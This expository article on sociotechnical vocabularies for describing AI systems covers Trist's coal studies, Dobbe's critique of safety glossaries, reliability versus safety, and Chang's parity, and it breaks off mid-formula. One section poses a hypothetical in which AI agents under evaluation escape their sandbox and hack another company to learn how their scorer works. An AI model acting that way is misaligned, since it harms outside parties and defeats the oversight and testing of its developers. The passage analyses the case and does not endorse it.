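# Sociotechnical lexicons for describing AI systems and their deployment contexts

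## What a sociotechnical lexicon is

A sociotechnical lexicon is a set of defined terms for describing an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. The usual technical vocabulary of AI has many words for a model and its errors, but far fewer for the people who use the model, the people they use it on, and what happens when the two groups disagree.

Suppose a hospital has a model that ranks patients by their risk of suddenly getting worse. A technical description would give its inputs (pulse, blood pressure, blood tests and age), its objective (predicting who will need intensive care within a day) and its accuracy on last year's records. It would leave out whether a nurse or a doctor acts on the ranking, and what they stop doing to act on it. Some patients may be missing from the list because nobody has taken their blood yet. Families may have someone to complain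 to if they think the ranking is wrong, or may not know it exists. All of this affects whether patients are harmed, and people from different professions can only discuss it properly if they mean the same things by their words.

### Glossaries, lexicons, taxonomies and ontologies

Collections of such words have several names, which differ mostly in how much structure they imply, though writers often use them interchangeably. The word *deployer* can illustrate the differences.

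A *glossary* is a list of terms with a definition for each. An entry might read, "Deployer: the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority." The entries don't have to be consistent with each other. The definition of "AI system" could come from a different standard and differ slightly from the meaning assumed in the entry for "deployer."

A *lexicon* is a set of terms defined so that people can use them together. For example, the entry for *deployer* relies on the lexicon's own definition of "AI system". The related term *AI subject* means a person or group that a deployer uses the system on, or that its use affects. When a hospital uses an AI system on its patients, the hospital is the deployer and the patients are AI subjects. An engineer and a lawyer can then both write about that use without first agreeing on what the terms mean.

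A *taxonomy* sorts the terms of a lexicon into categories and sub-categories. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) adopts one from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Its broadest category is "stakeholder", which covers everyone an AI system involves or affects. "AI actors" are the stakeholders who play an active part in the system's life cycle, including deployers. A patient whom the model ranks is a stakeholder but usually not an AI actor, so using these categories already involves a judgment about who has an active role and who is only affected.

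An *ontology* also defines the relations between its terms, usually in a form that software can query. "A deployer uses an AI system" and "an AI system has an AI subject" become statements of a fixed type, so a regulator could search a database for every system that a hospital deploys on patients. AIRO and VAIR, two vocabularies for describing AI risk, work this way. The drawback is that someone has to decide every relation in advance, including those people still dispute.

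Since taxonomies and ontologies are lexicons with extra structure, "lexicon" also serves as the general word.

### Where the word "sociotechnical" comes from

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. Trist (1981), a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, gives a first-hand account in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. In 1949, productivity in Britain's newly nationalised mines was not keeping up with the new machinery, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported an unusual working arrangement in a new seam, the Haighmoor.

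The men there worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Miners had commonly worked like this before mechanisation. The "longwall" method then enlarged the scale of operations, gave each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate the work. At the Haighmoor, the men had returned to the older way of working at a higher level of mechanisation. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men had proposed who would do what.

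Trist concluded that the machinery had not dictated how work was organised. He proposed treating a workplace as a *socio-technical system* of people and equipment, in which output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the two fit together. His colleague Fred Emery later called the aim of achieving this fit "joint optimization". The equipment obeys the laws of nature and the people have their own purposes, but neither can turn an input into an output without the other. A designer who perfects only the equipment or only the social arrangements therefore gets a worse system than was possible.

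The most careful quantitative evidence comes from a later study in the Durham coalfield. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces that used the same cutting technology in the same seam at neighbouring pits. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one team, rotated through the tasks and shared their earnings equally.

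The conventional team spent 32 per cent of its time on work that did not advance the daily cycle of cutting, filling and moving equipment. Work that one group had created for another made up 25 percentage points of that. For example, the men who shovelled coal had little reason to care whether their roof supports got in the way of the men who came next to move the conveyor. On the composite face, such work took less than 1 per cent of the time. Absence was 20 per cent on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent on the composite one. The composite face produced 5.3 tons per man per shift and the conventional face 3.5, though the composite face also had thicker coal and better haulage. After allowing for both, the researchers estimated that the conventional face produced 78 per cent of what it could have, and the composite face 95 per cent.

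This is only one pair of faces, and Trist and colleagues claim only to have established the direction of the effect. The obvious worry is that pay explains the difference, since men who share one pay packet have a reason not to make work for each other, whatever their rota. A further comparison helps a little, because it looked at two composite faces under the same pay agreement, one of which kept its men closer to fixed jobs. The face with freer rotation came 2 to 3 percentage points closer to its estimated output throughout, and its absence rate held steady when the work got heavier, while the other's rose. The output gap is small, but these two faces differed much less in organisation than the first pair.

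But the regional coal board feared that self-managing groups would weaken its power. It stopped the research on the Haighmoor seam and, according to Trist, objected to any mention of the seam in Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*.

Writers on AI have inherited both the word and the aim. *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems* (Chu, 2021) returns to the coal studies and calls for solutions that serve the technical and social systems together. In the mines, though, the people in the "social system" ran the machinery, and at the Haighmoor they had designed their own working arrangements, whereas the patient on a ranked list neither runs the system nor designs how it is used. Better teamwork among the nurses might improve the ward without giving the patient anyone to complain to.

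### Ackerman's gap

Joint optimisation assumes that a good fit between people and equipment exists. Mark Ackerman, a computer scientist, doubted this for software. He worked in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how groups use computers to do things together. In *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, Ackerman (2000) named the "social–technical gap" between what researchers know a system must support in people's dealings with each other and the part of it that engineers can build.

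Ackerman's example was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web privacy standard. A website would send the browser a machine-readable statement of its privacy practices, and the browser would compare it with preferences the user had already set. To set them properly, a user would have to decide, for every piece of information, which of all possible recipients may have it. Sorting recipients into groups doesn't fully solve this problem, because people make exceptions every day and hardly notice. He might give his telephone number to colleagues and hide it from all students, but then want one prized undergraduate to have it too.

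Ackerman traced the trouble to three features of the software. It makes coarser distinctions than people do, forces them to announce a change of role that would normally pass without comment, and requires a definite answer where they prefer to leave matters vague. He said designers understood the problem and had tried hard, but did not know how to build what the social findings called for.

The example is dated, since software that accepts ordinary sentences can probably handle the undergraduate's case better than a fixed set of preferences could. But Ackerman also held that choosing categories is political, because people differ over how to group the same situation, and we still have to decide whose grouping fluent software should follow. As early as 1997, in *Communication and Collaboration from a CSCW Perspective*, he warned that systems with or without AI would distort the way people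 collaborate unless their designers understood how groups work.

This gap is central to Dobbe and colleagues' account of AI. They attribute the continuing harms of AI systems to it, and they wrote a lexicon, now usually called the "Hard Choices" lexicon, to help developers and the public identify where it occurs.

### The basic technical terms

Their lexicon starts with the words engineers already use, and the rest of the subject relies on them. These words apply to the hospital as follows.

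- A *model* is a mathematical representation of the environment, often with parameters that a computer has learned from data. In the hospital it is the formula that turns a patient's measurements into a risk. (In everyday usage, "the model" also means the whole trained program.)
- An *agent* is an entity that acts on its own towards a goal. It may be a person or a machine.
- The *environment* is the domain that a machine agent perceives through sensors and changes through actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. A robot has cameras and motors. The hospital's program has patient records and a screen.
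- An *objective function* puts the agent's goal into mathematics. Here it might be a score for how closely the predicted risks match the list of patients who did go to intensive care.
- A *specification* is the statement of what a system is to do and of how its success is judged. Dobbe and colleagues use the word for the definitions of all the items above, sensors and actuators included.

The hospital example fits these terms a bit awkwardly, because the ranking affects a patient only through a member of staff who reads it and acts, or fails to. Under these definitions, the agent could be either the program or the program together with the nurse, so the person writing the description has to choose where to draw the line.

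### Where the system stops

The *system boundary* determines which parts and people a description includes in the system. Dobbe and colleagues draw it around the technical elements as well as human agents, processes and supporting infrastructure. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) similarly defines a sociotechnical AI system as consisting of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. Their interactions produce the behaviour that matters.

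Moving the system's boundary changes what can count as a cause. Suppose a patient near the bottom of the hospital's list collapses and nobody notices for an hour. If the system is only the model, the cause is a wrong prediction and the remedy is more data. If the system also includes the ward, the causes may also include nurses cutting back their routine rounds because they trusted the list, and somebody allowing them to. Those rounds would have caught the patient despite the wrong prediction.

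Dobbe discusses a real case of this kind. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S crashed near Williston, Florida, while its "Autopilot" driving feature was on. A tractor-trailer had driven across the highway in front of it, the car did not brake, and the Tesla's driver died. In its first statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged with their hands on the wheel. In this account, the system consists of the car and its driver over a few seconds, and the cause of the crash is that both failed to see the trailer.

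The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, agreed that both drivers had made errors, but it also counted the automation's design, and how people could use it, as part of what had failed. Autopilot let a driver disengage for long periods and use it in ways Tesla warned against. Tesla also had not designed it to recognise a truck crossing its path. The board and Tesla could agree about what happened on the road, but Tesla's account mainly calls for more attentive drivers, while the board's points towards a car that prevents long inattention or restricts Autopilot to places where its blind spots can't kill anyone.

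When Trist and colleagues first showed coal managers the results from the conventional face, the managers did not believe that the organisation of the team was at fault. They conveniently blamed the face, calling it a special case in an area close to exhaustion where it had made little sense to invest. Some months later the researchers visited the newer faces, for which the managers had high hopes. The managers were partly right, since there were fewer interruptions from outside, but the men were still leaving coal behind, though less of it and less often.

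A system boundary that includes all of society would cover every cause of a problem but wouldn't help anyone fix it. Dobbe recommends including the conditions behind accidents over which the designers have some control, and relying on institutions to address the rest. He applies this to predictive policing, where a model forecasts crime. A model can pass a fairness test and still be used by a police force that makes more arrests in neighbourhoods it already over-polices, and those arrests then become training data for the next model. To see this loop, a designer has to include both the source of the data and the use of the forecasts in the system.

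The rule is sensible, but it depends on what counts as "control". A software supplier can say with some truth that it doesn't control the patrols, and the police can say the same of the model. If each draws its boundary accordingly, the loop between the model and the patrols may fall outside both. Dobbe replies that somebody also has to design the institutions that assign these responsibilities, which means describing them first.

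Once people and institutions are inside the boundary there is a great deal to describe, and the existing vocabularies have specialised. They do five jobs between them, here applied to the hospital's ranking:

| Job | What people can put into words with it |
|---|---|
| Naming unsettled norms | Whom the ranking should serve, where staff, managers and patients have no agreed answer |
| Comparing communities | What engineers, doctors and lawyers each mean when they call the ranking "safe" or "fair" |
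| Tracing hazards | Which conditions on the ward could lead to a death, and who is in a position to prevent them |
| Describing the setting of use | Who uses the ranking, on whom, for what purpose and under which rules |
| Classifying harm | What kind of damage a patient or group has suffered, in categories that let people count similar cases |

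## What technical definitions of safety leave out

Engineers can define a model's accuracy without mentioning anyone who uses it, but researchers disagree about whether safety can be defined the same way. If it can, sociotechnical terms are a supplement, useful once a model is deployed. Otherwise, laboratories and governments that measure only the model have been measuring something narrower than safety.

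Much of the recent argument concerns the glossary in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The report surveys the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many uses, such as chatbots. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel. Dobbe (2025) replied about a week later in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, which he wrote quickly ahead of a summit in Paris and did not present as complete.

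The 2025 glossary defined a "system" as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, into an application that people can interact with. It did not count those people as part of the system. It defined "safety" as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and its examples of what to avoid were dangerous information, nefarious uses, and costly malfunctions where the stakes are high. Dobbe objects that the entry for "system" describes only the technical part of an AI system. He criticizes the entry for "safety" less harshly, since nefarious uses and high stakes concern a system's surroundings.

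The definitions matter to him because where they set a system's boundary determines which remedies a safety team considers. This definition would leave out training the staff, writing them a protocol or banning a use.

In the body of the 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues gave a broader account of safety than in the glossary. They described system safety as an approach that considers organisational structures and human factors as well as hardware and software. Dobbe welcomed this, but complained that the executive summary left it out.

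### The argument, premise by premise

Dobbe does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Whether a system is safe depends on how all its parts behave together, in the surroundings where people use it.
2. Those parts include people, and the rules and instructions they work under.
3. Technical terms describe only the model and the software around it.
4. So technical terms alone are not enough to show that a system is safe.

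The idea that safety is a property of the whole system comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that manages hazards throughout a system's life, and especially from Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use the history of disasters to argue for it. Their title adapts *Unsafe at any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on a car industry that blamed crashes on individual drivers. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for models that rank or classify. For the hospital's model, it would be the probability that a randomly chosen patient who later needed intensive care ranked above a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

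A high AUC doesn't rule out harm, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used each patient's healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It could still have passed a test of how well it predicted costs. Its developers missed the problem even though they were worried about bias.

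Few would deny that people and work instructions affect what happens on a ward, but Dobbe's claim that safety cannot be properly described in technical terms is less certain. Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that safety researchers also study how a cockpit display crowded with information slows a pilot's reactions. A technical vocabulary could presumably also cover a nurse, or at least her workload and response times. Dobbe's premise is true by definition if "technical" means "about artefacts only", but if it means "measurable by engineers", he has found a gap in current practice that engineers could fill. His evidence mostly shows that this particular glossary did not describe safety properly.

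The conclusion also applies only to showing that a system is safe. It can take much less evidence to show that one is unsafe. If a model gives working instructions for a chemical weapon to anyone who asks, an evaluator can conclude that it is unsafe without visiting the ward.

### What changed in the 2026 glossary

A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rewrote both entries. Dobbe's criticism may or may not have influenced the changes.

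Dobbe was surprised that the 2025 glossary had an entry for "system" but none for "AI system". The new entry is headed "(AI) System" and covers one or more models integrated with other components, such as a chat interface, to support deployment and operation. It no longer lists content filters as an example or mentions users. "Other components" could in principle include a nurse, but the neighbouring entry on system integration describes combining a model with "other software components", which suggests that the phrase was not meant to cover people. The glossary is therefore no closer to Dobbe's position on this point.

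The revised definition of safety is the property of being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and it refers to harm rather than harmful outputs. An innocent-looking output can now count against a system if it leads someone to make a fatal mistake, while an offensive output need not count if nobody reads it. The word "unlikely" also makes safety a matter of degree.

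Accidents that involve neither misuse nor malfunction remain a doubtful case. The glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Suppose that the hospital's list, which missed a patient after the nurses had cut back their rounds, performed exactly as its supplier promised, including its rate of misses. Nobody misused the list, and whether it malfunctioned depends on whether anyone "intended" the ordinary error rate, which seems a poor basis for judging safety.

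Other entries come closer to what Dobbe wanted. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context", a condition missing from the entry for safety. The entry for systems-theoretic process analysis, a method of hazard analysis, covers accidents that arise from interactions between system parts, human factors and the environment. "Passive loss of control" refers to a society's over-reliance on AI. Readers can piece together a fairly sociotechnical account of safety from the whole glossary, but the entry for "safety" focuses on misuse and malfunction.

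Research agendas have also taken up the term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has a separate heading for "System safety assessment" in its chapter on risk.

### Reliability and safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has separate entries for reliability and safety. It defines reliability as a system consistently performing its intended function under the conditions it was designed for. Dobbe thinks that AI researchers treat the two as the same in practice. Engineers can measure the reliability of a single component, such as a model, but safety depends on everything the component interacts with. Leveson argues that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents came from broken parts, but that it no longer is for systems that run on software.

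Dobbe's textual evidence for the confusion of reliability with safety is a bit thin. He cites the 2025 report's statement that no method can yet reliably prevent even plainly unsafe actions by a model. "Reliably" there describes the methods, and a person can want a reliable method of preventing unsafe actions without equating reliability with safety. He is right, though, that the sentence treats safety as a property of the model.

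His main claims are that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. To show that it is not sufficient, he uses the example of facial recognition, which has become steadily more accurate. People who want to marginalise a group can find its members more dependably with an accurate system than with a poor one, and so do more harm.

This is a real harm, but it is a weak objection to either glossary, since both count malicious use against safety. The healthcare model is a harder case for them, because everyone involved meant well. Kroll and colleagues' account of the Boeing 737 MAX-8 is harder still. A subsystem new to the MAX-8 had performed successfully in one of Boeing's military tankers, and Boeing argued to regulators that this showed it was safe. But the MAX-8 version had important differences that nobody told the pilots about. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the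 fleet was grounded for well over a year.

Dobbe uses weather forecasts in aviation to show that accuracy is not necessary for safety. Forecasts are often wrong, and a wrong one can be costly, but it rarely has to be dangerous because the wider system helps prevent a crash. Real-time measurements correct the forecast, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

The example depends on a second source of information and enough time to act on it. Some part of the chain has to be dependable, even if it isn't the forecast. A patient whose only protection is the ranked list has no second source and little time, so for that patient the model's reliability is nearly the same as safety. Dobbe's claim is therefore about any single component, and it should not reassure a hospital that has removed its other safeguards.

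Leveson adds that reliability and safety can conflict. On the ward, this could happen if nurses come to trust the list as it improves and drop rounds that mostly confirm it. There would be fewer misses, but nobody would catch those that remain. Whether patients end up better off depends on how many misses the improvement removes and how many rounds the nurses drop. The model's score measures only the reduction in misses.

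### Who decides what counts as harm

Besides the question of causes, the word "harmful" poses a separate problem because somebody has to decide which outputs it applies to.

This was a recurring topic at a workshop at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023, which brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises the talks. Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic described an experiment with the "constitution", a list of principles that a language model uses to rank possible answers during training. Anthropic's researchers had written earlier constitutions themselves, but this time they asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules and add their own, and kept the rules that attracted enough agreement.

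The public's constitution differed significantly from the developers' own. When the researchers trained a model on each, the two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test. So who wrote the rules had a small but measurable effect. Audience members also raised concerns that no test of the model could settle. They worried that keeping only rules with broad agreement would favour majorities, and after a similar project from Google DeepMind, they asked whether a company should run such a process at all.

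Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, used a mathematical result from technical AI safety to argue for wider participation. Suppose someone cares about several independent features of the world but can only write down an objective that contains some of them. He and Simon Zhuang proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a process that keeps optimising this incomplete objective eventually reaches states that are arbitrarily bad by the person's own standards. The optimiser keeps reducing the features that the objective omits in order to increase the ones it includes. If the hospital's objective counts only early warnings, more and more nursing time could go into producing them, leaving less for patients who need something else.

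Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the same theorem by letting each feature stand for something that a different person cares about. If a developer forgets to ask someone and leaves them out of the objective, that person ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the gains. Some in the audience doubted how far this applies to real systems, because the conclusion may not follow when the features depend on each other. For example, nurses with more time might give more early warnings as well as better care.

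### What a developer can control

Testing models is still useful. Kroll and colleagues accept that good results on model-level tests are necessary for responsible design, and object only to treating them as proof of safety. Dobbe allows that evidence about a model's outputs could by itself be grounds for reconsidering its use. Some capabilities are dangerous in nearly every setting, and the developer is in the best position to address those. For example, filtering instructions for a weapon out of the training data protects every hospital, school and police force that later uses the model, while a protocol on one hospital ward protects only that ward.

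Developers can also reply that they control the model but not what people do with it. The 2026 glossary defines "open-ended domains" as settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot foresee and test every use. If developers had to describe each setting before they could talk about safety, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could never talk about it.

Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because people can state safety goals only for a system in a particular context, and then translate them into requirements for the model. A general-purpose model has no such context to start from. He connects this with Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Software has few of the physical limits that constrain other machines, so its makers tend to patch problems with more layers of software until nobody understands the whole. For many safety-critical settings, he recommends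 simpler models or other solutions.

That advice is workable for a hospital choosing what to buy, but it doesn't help much with a doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone. System safety methods are also hard to apply to chatbots. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented systems-theoretic process analysis as a tool for AI, and participants discussed its limits. An analyst needs some control over the system and has to know beforehand which losses matter. Both are difficult with a chatbot because its inputs and outputs are so open.

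Dobbe's answer is better when he turns from control to foresight. The 2025 report discussed "unintended" harm to users from malfunctioning AI, and he asks whose intentions are meant. Once developers know that a model tends to malfunction in certain ways, they can foresee the harm even if they can't see each use, whereas a layperson may be unable to spot it. Leaving users to do the checking creates what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for something that others were better placed to prevent. A developer can therefore be responsible for warnings, restrictions and monitoring without controlling every use.

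Developers could also publish more of what they know. Rishi Bommasani told the workshop about an index that rated developers on 100 indicators of transparency. In 2023, none of the developers it rated disclosed the downstream impact of its flagship model.

### How wide the term should be

One definition of safety can be wider than another because it includes more in the system or because it counts more kinds of harm. Dobbe's complaint about the glossary concerns what the system includes, while the debate over whether "AI safety" should cover biased hiring, lonely chatbot users or human extinction is about which harms count. People who agree on one question often disagree on the other.

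*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for a definition that covers the widest range of harms. It defines AI safety as a research field, to which a project belongs if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the "Safety Conception". They say many researchers would probably agree with it if asked, but act as if a narrower definition were true. Some treat the field as being about future catastrophes (the "Catastrophic Conception"), and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering (the "Engineering Conception").

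The two philosophers choose between these concepts by asking which would best explain why the central research projects belong together and best help to reduce harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception does badly at the first, because most technical work studies models that exist now and has no special connection with catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training data. The Engineering Conception excludes theoretical work, such as arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

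This last point also counts against some sociotechnical writers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list Dobbe's 2022 chapter among works that connect AI safety with safety engineering. They don't object to writers who only want to borrow lessons from safety engineering, but they reject the stronger claim that its methods define AI safety.

The authors compare three imaginary research communities and conclude that one that ranks projects only by expected harm reduction will reduce more harm than one that first rules out some projects. This is almost certainly true if the community can estimate expected harm reduction. Often it can't, and a narrower field might then do better because its members understand each other's work. To readers who fear that catastrophes would lose priority, the authors reply that work on them would keep whatever priority it merits, though they suspect it merits no more than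 other work.

They also deny that their concept is trivially broad. It excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish, because none of this research mainly aims to prevent harm.

Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of "safety" has changed, without saying whether the change is good. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. It later spread "horizontally" to new kinds of case, such as adults at work, and "vertically" to milder ones, such as a single unintentional act. Fearnley and Habli start with a common definition of safety from safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health,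 property or the environment. Beyond that definition, "safety" in AI has expanded horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to mental and emotional wellbeing.

Whether existential risk is a later addition to the meaning of "safety" depends on the baseline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety", so it is not a later addition when measured from the start of the field. Fearnley and Habli instead start with "safety" as an engineering term that a new field took over.

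They see benefits in expanding the definition of safety. A developer who writes a safety case now has to specify which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas everyone would once have assumed that it covered physical injury. They also report drawbacks. After the 2023 AI safety summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also handling discrimination and retraining people who had lost their jobs.

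The sources differ on both kinds of width:

| Source | What belongs to the system | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Models and other software | Any harm, with misuse and malfunction as the named routes |
| Safety science, as Fearnley and Habli describe it | The system in its operating context | Damage to health, property and the environment |
| Dobbe | Software, people, protocols and work instructions | Physical, social and ecological |
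| Kroll and colleagues | All of these, plus incentives, culture and political and economic forces | Harms to people and groups from real systems, with speculative future AI set aside |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Not specified, since they define a field | Any, catastrophic or not |

Each side of the dispute over harms accuses the other of making "safetywashing" easier. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that companies will talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation today. Fearnley and Habli report the opposite worry, that if safety is not kept distinct from other good qualities, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Companies can probably do both, so the accusation is a poor reason to prefer either definition. Both are harder for a company that has to name the harm and the system it means, and Fearnley and Habli themselves advise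 people to state what they mean by safety.

### An imagined break-in

A hypothetical incident can show what counts as a cause in the technical and sociotechnical vocabularies. Suppose a developer was evaluating the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, which it had tried to isolate from the outside world. The agents escaped and broke into another company to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The developer traced the attack to its own agents only after the victim had made it public.

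In the 2026 glossary's terms, the causes lie in the agents and the barriers around them. The agents showed *misalignment*, a tendency to use their capabilities against human intentions. The *sandboxing* that should have kept them from affecting the outside world failed. Because the agents went after the scorer, there may also have been *goal misspecification*, where the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted. These terms suggest better training and stronger barriers as remedies. The case also supports the developers' argument, because an ability to break into companies is dangerous wherever a model runs, and somebody has to test for it.

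Reliability is less help. The evaluation was about hacking, and the agents hacked rather well.

Dobbe or Kroll and colleagues would define the system as the whole evaluation, including the staff who ran it and the outside company it could reach. On that definition, three things together caused the incident. The developer ran many agents with dangerous skills, relied on isolation that did not hold, and was slow to notice that the attackers were its own agents. This description raises the questions of who was watching the agents, who could have stopped the test and who should have warned the victim. The glossary's entry for monitoring a running system describes a process without assigning it to anyone. Another entry names governments and developers as monitors, but it applies only after deployment, and these agents were still in testing.

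An incident like this would still be awkward for Kroll and colleagues, who reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself because they think these distract from how real systems fail. They could fairly reply that an imagined case proves nothing about real ones. But if a system did fail in this way, the agents' aims would be part of the cause. Kroll and colleagues' approach can treat agents that attack a company together as interacting components, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to harm from autonomous agents. To describe what the agents were trying to do, such as finding out how they were being marked, an investigator would still need words like "misalignment", which come from the technical research that Kroll and colleagues criticise.

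## Terms for disagreement over what a system should do

The word "misalignment" works best when people agree on what they want from a system. If a hospital's nurses, managers and patients want different things from the same program, whatever it does will go against somebody's intentions. Dobbe and colleagues wrote the Hard Choices lexicon largely for cases like this.

Suppose the hospital also has a program that chooses which discharged patients get a follow-up call from a nurse. About 100 patients go home each day, and the nurses have time to call 20. The hospital may not know which patients want a call. It may also have no agreed rule on whether to call the patients in greatest need or those a call would help most. These are often different people, since a very ill patient may gain little from advice over the phone.

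### Five layers of terms

The lexicon's 33 entries build up in layers. The first layer is the engineers' vocabulary of agents, environments, objective functions and specifications. The next contains definitions that the OECD adopted in 2019, which cover the system in use. They include the *lifecycle*, which runs from planning and data collection through testing and deployment to monitoring, when the operators may decide to retire the system.

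The entries aren't always consistent. The plural "stakeholders" includes everyone affected, but the next entry defines a single "stakeholder" as someone with a vested interest in how the system performs. A discharged patient who has never heard of the calling program therefore fits the first definition but arguably not the second.

The third layer comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems behave in response to feedback. *Feedback* is information about the results of a system's actions that can be used to guide later ones, as when a nurse's notes on yesterday's calls change who gets a call tomorrow. Dobbe and colleagues contrast cybernetics with *value alignment*, the attempt to build systems that can learn the structure of human values. They object that it assumes such a structure already exists. In cybernetics, people keep revising what counts as good performance as they see the results.

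Feedback only helps if someone can tell a good result from a bad one, and the nurses and managers may disagree about which is which. The last two layers come from philosophy. Ruth Chang's work on *parity* describes choices in which neither option is better, and Elizabeth Anderson's work on democracy treats *dissent* as a form of feedback.

### Norms to learn and norms to settle

The lexicon defines *normativity* as people expecting each other to keep to agreed standards of behaviour. It distinguishes *normative uncertainty*, where an agent must learn unknown features of its environment to behave optimally, from *normative indeterminacy*, where the specification is incomplete because no prior standard or consensus exists.

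Which patients want a call is an example of normative uncertainty. The hospital can ask them, or record who picks up and who hangs up early, and a program can learn the pattern. If the hospital has never agreed on a rule for whether need or expected benefit ranks first, the ranking is indeterminate. A program could still learn from old call records, for example, that nurses usually rang the sickest patients first, but this may only have been a habit.

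The lexicon gives no way to tell which of the two a developer is facing. A rough test is to ask what evidence would end the argument. If the nurses and managers agreed on every fact about every patient and still ranked them differently, more data about patients wouldn't help. The staff might still come to agree if they thought about it for longer, and a value-learning researcher could suggest having a program try to predict what they would decide. But the hospital has to make calls tomorrow, and the staff have not yet agreed to be bound by such a prediction.

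The term "normative uncertainty" has another meaning in moral philosophy. As Dobbe and colleagues report, the philosopher William MacAskill uses it for the position of someone who is drawn to several moral doctrines and still has to act. He looks for second-order norms to guide such a person. In his usage, a manager who can't tell whether need or benefit is the right principle has normative uncertainty, but one who doesn't know who wants a call is only missing a fact. A philosopher and a reader of the lexicon could therefore use the term for different parts of the hospital's problem.

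In a 2019 version of the paper, Dobbe and colleagues used one term, "normative uncertainty", for both halves of the problem. Naming them separately was an improvement because one half calls for a survey or a learning algorithm, while the other requires people to meet and discuss it.

However, because the lexicon defines norms by agreement, a bad rule can count as settled. If everyone at the hospital agreed to call only patients with private insurance, there would be no indeterminacy until somebody objected.

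### Parity and hard choices

Even after a meeting, the hospital may find that neither rule is better. The rules may be equally good, in which case it could toss a coin. Chang (2002) argued in *The possibility of parity* that options can instead be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good.

Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) supports this with what she calls the Small Improvement Argument. Her example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, but it works for the hospital too:

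1. After careful thought, the hospital's ethics committee judges that calling by need is neither better nor worse than calling by benefit.
2. Someone finds time for one more call a day under the need rule. The improved need rule is better than the original one.
3. The committee still judges that the improved need rule is no better than the benefit rule.
4. If the original need rule and the benefit rule had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So they were not equally good.

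The argument leaves open the possibility that the rules can be compared. Chang analyses a comparison by asking whether there is a difference in value and whether it favours one option. If one option is better, the difference favours that option. If the two are equally good, there is no difference in value. If they are on a par, there is a difference in value, but it favours neither. This can happen when options are very different in kind but, in her phrase, "in the same neighborhood" of value.

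Software that ranks options by a single score cannot represent parity. The improved need rule is better than the original, yet both are on a par with the benefit rule. If parity were recorded as a tied score, both need rules would have to score the same as the benefit rule, but the better need rule must score higher than the other. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that giving each option a range of values is also incompatible with parity, and she gives a mathematical proof.

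The calling program still has to put patients in order. The usual method is to give each patient a score such as

score = *w* × need + (1 − *w*) × benefit,

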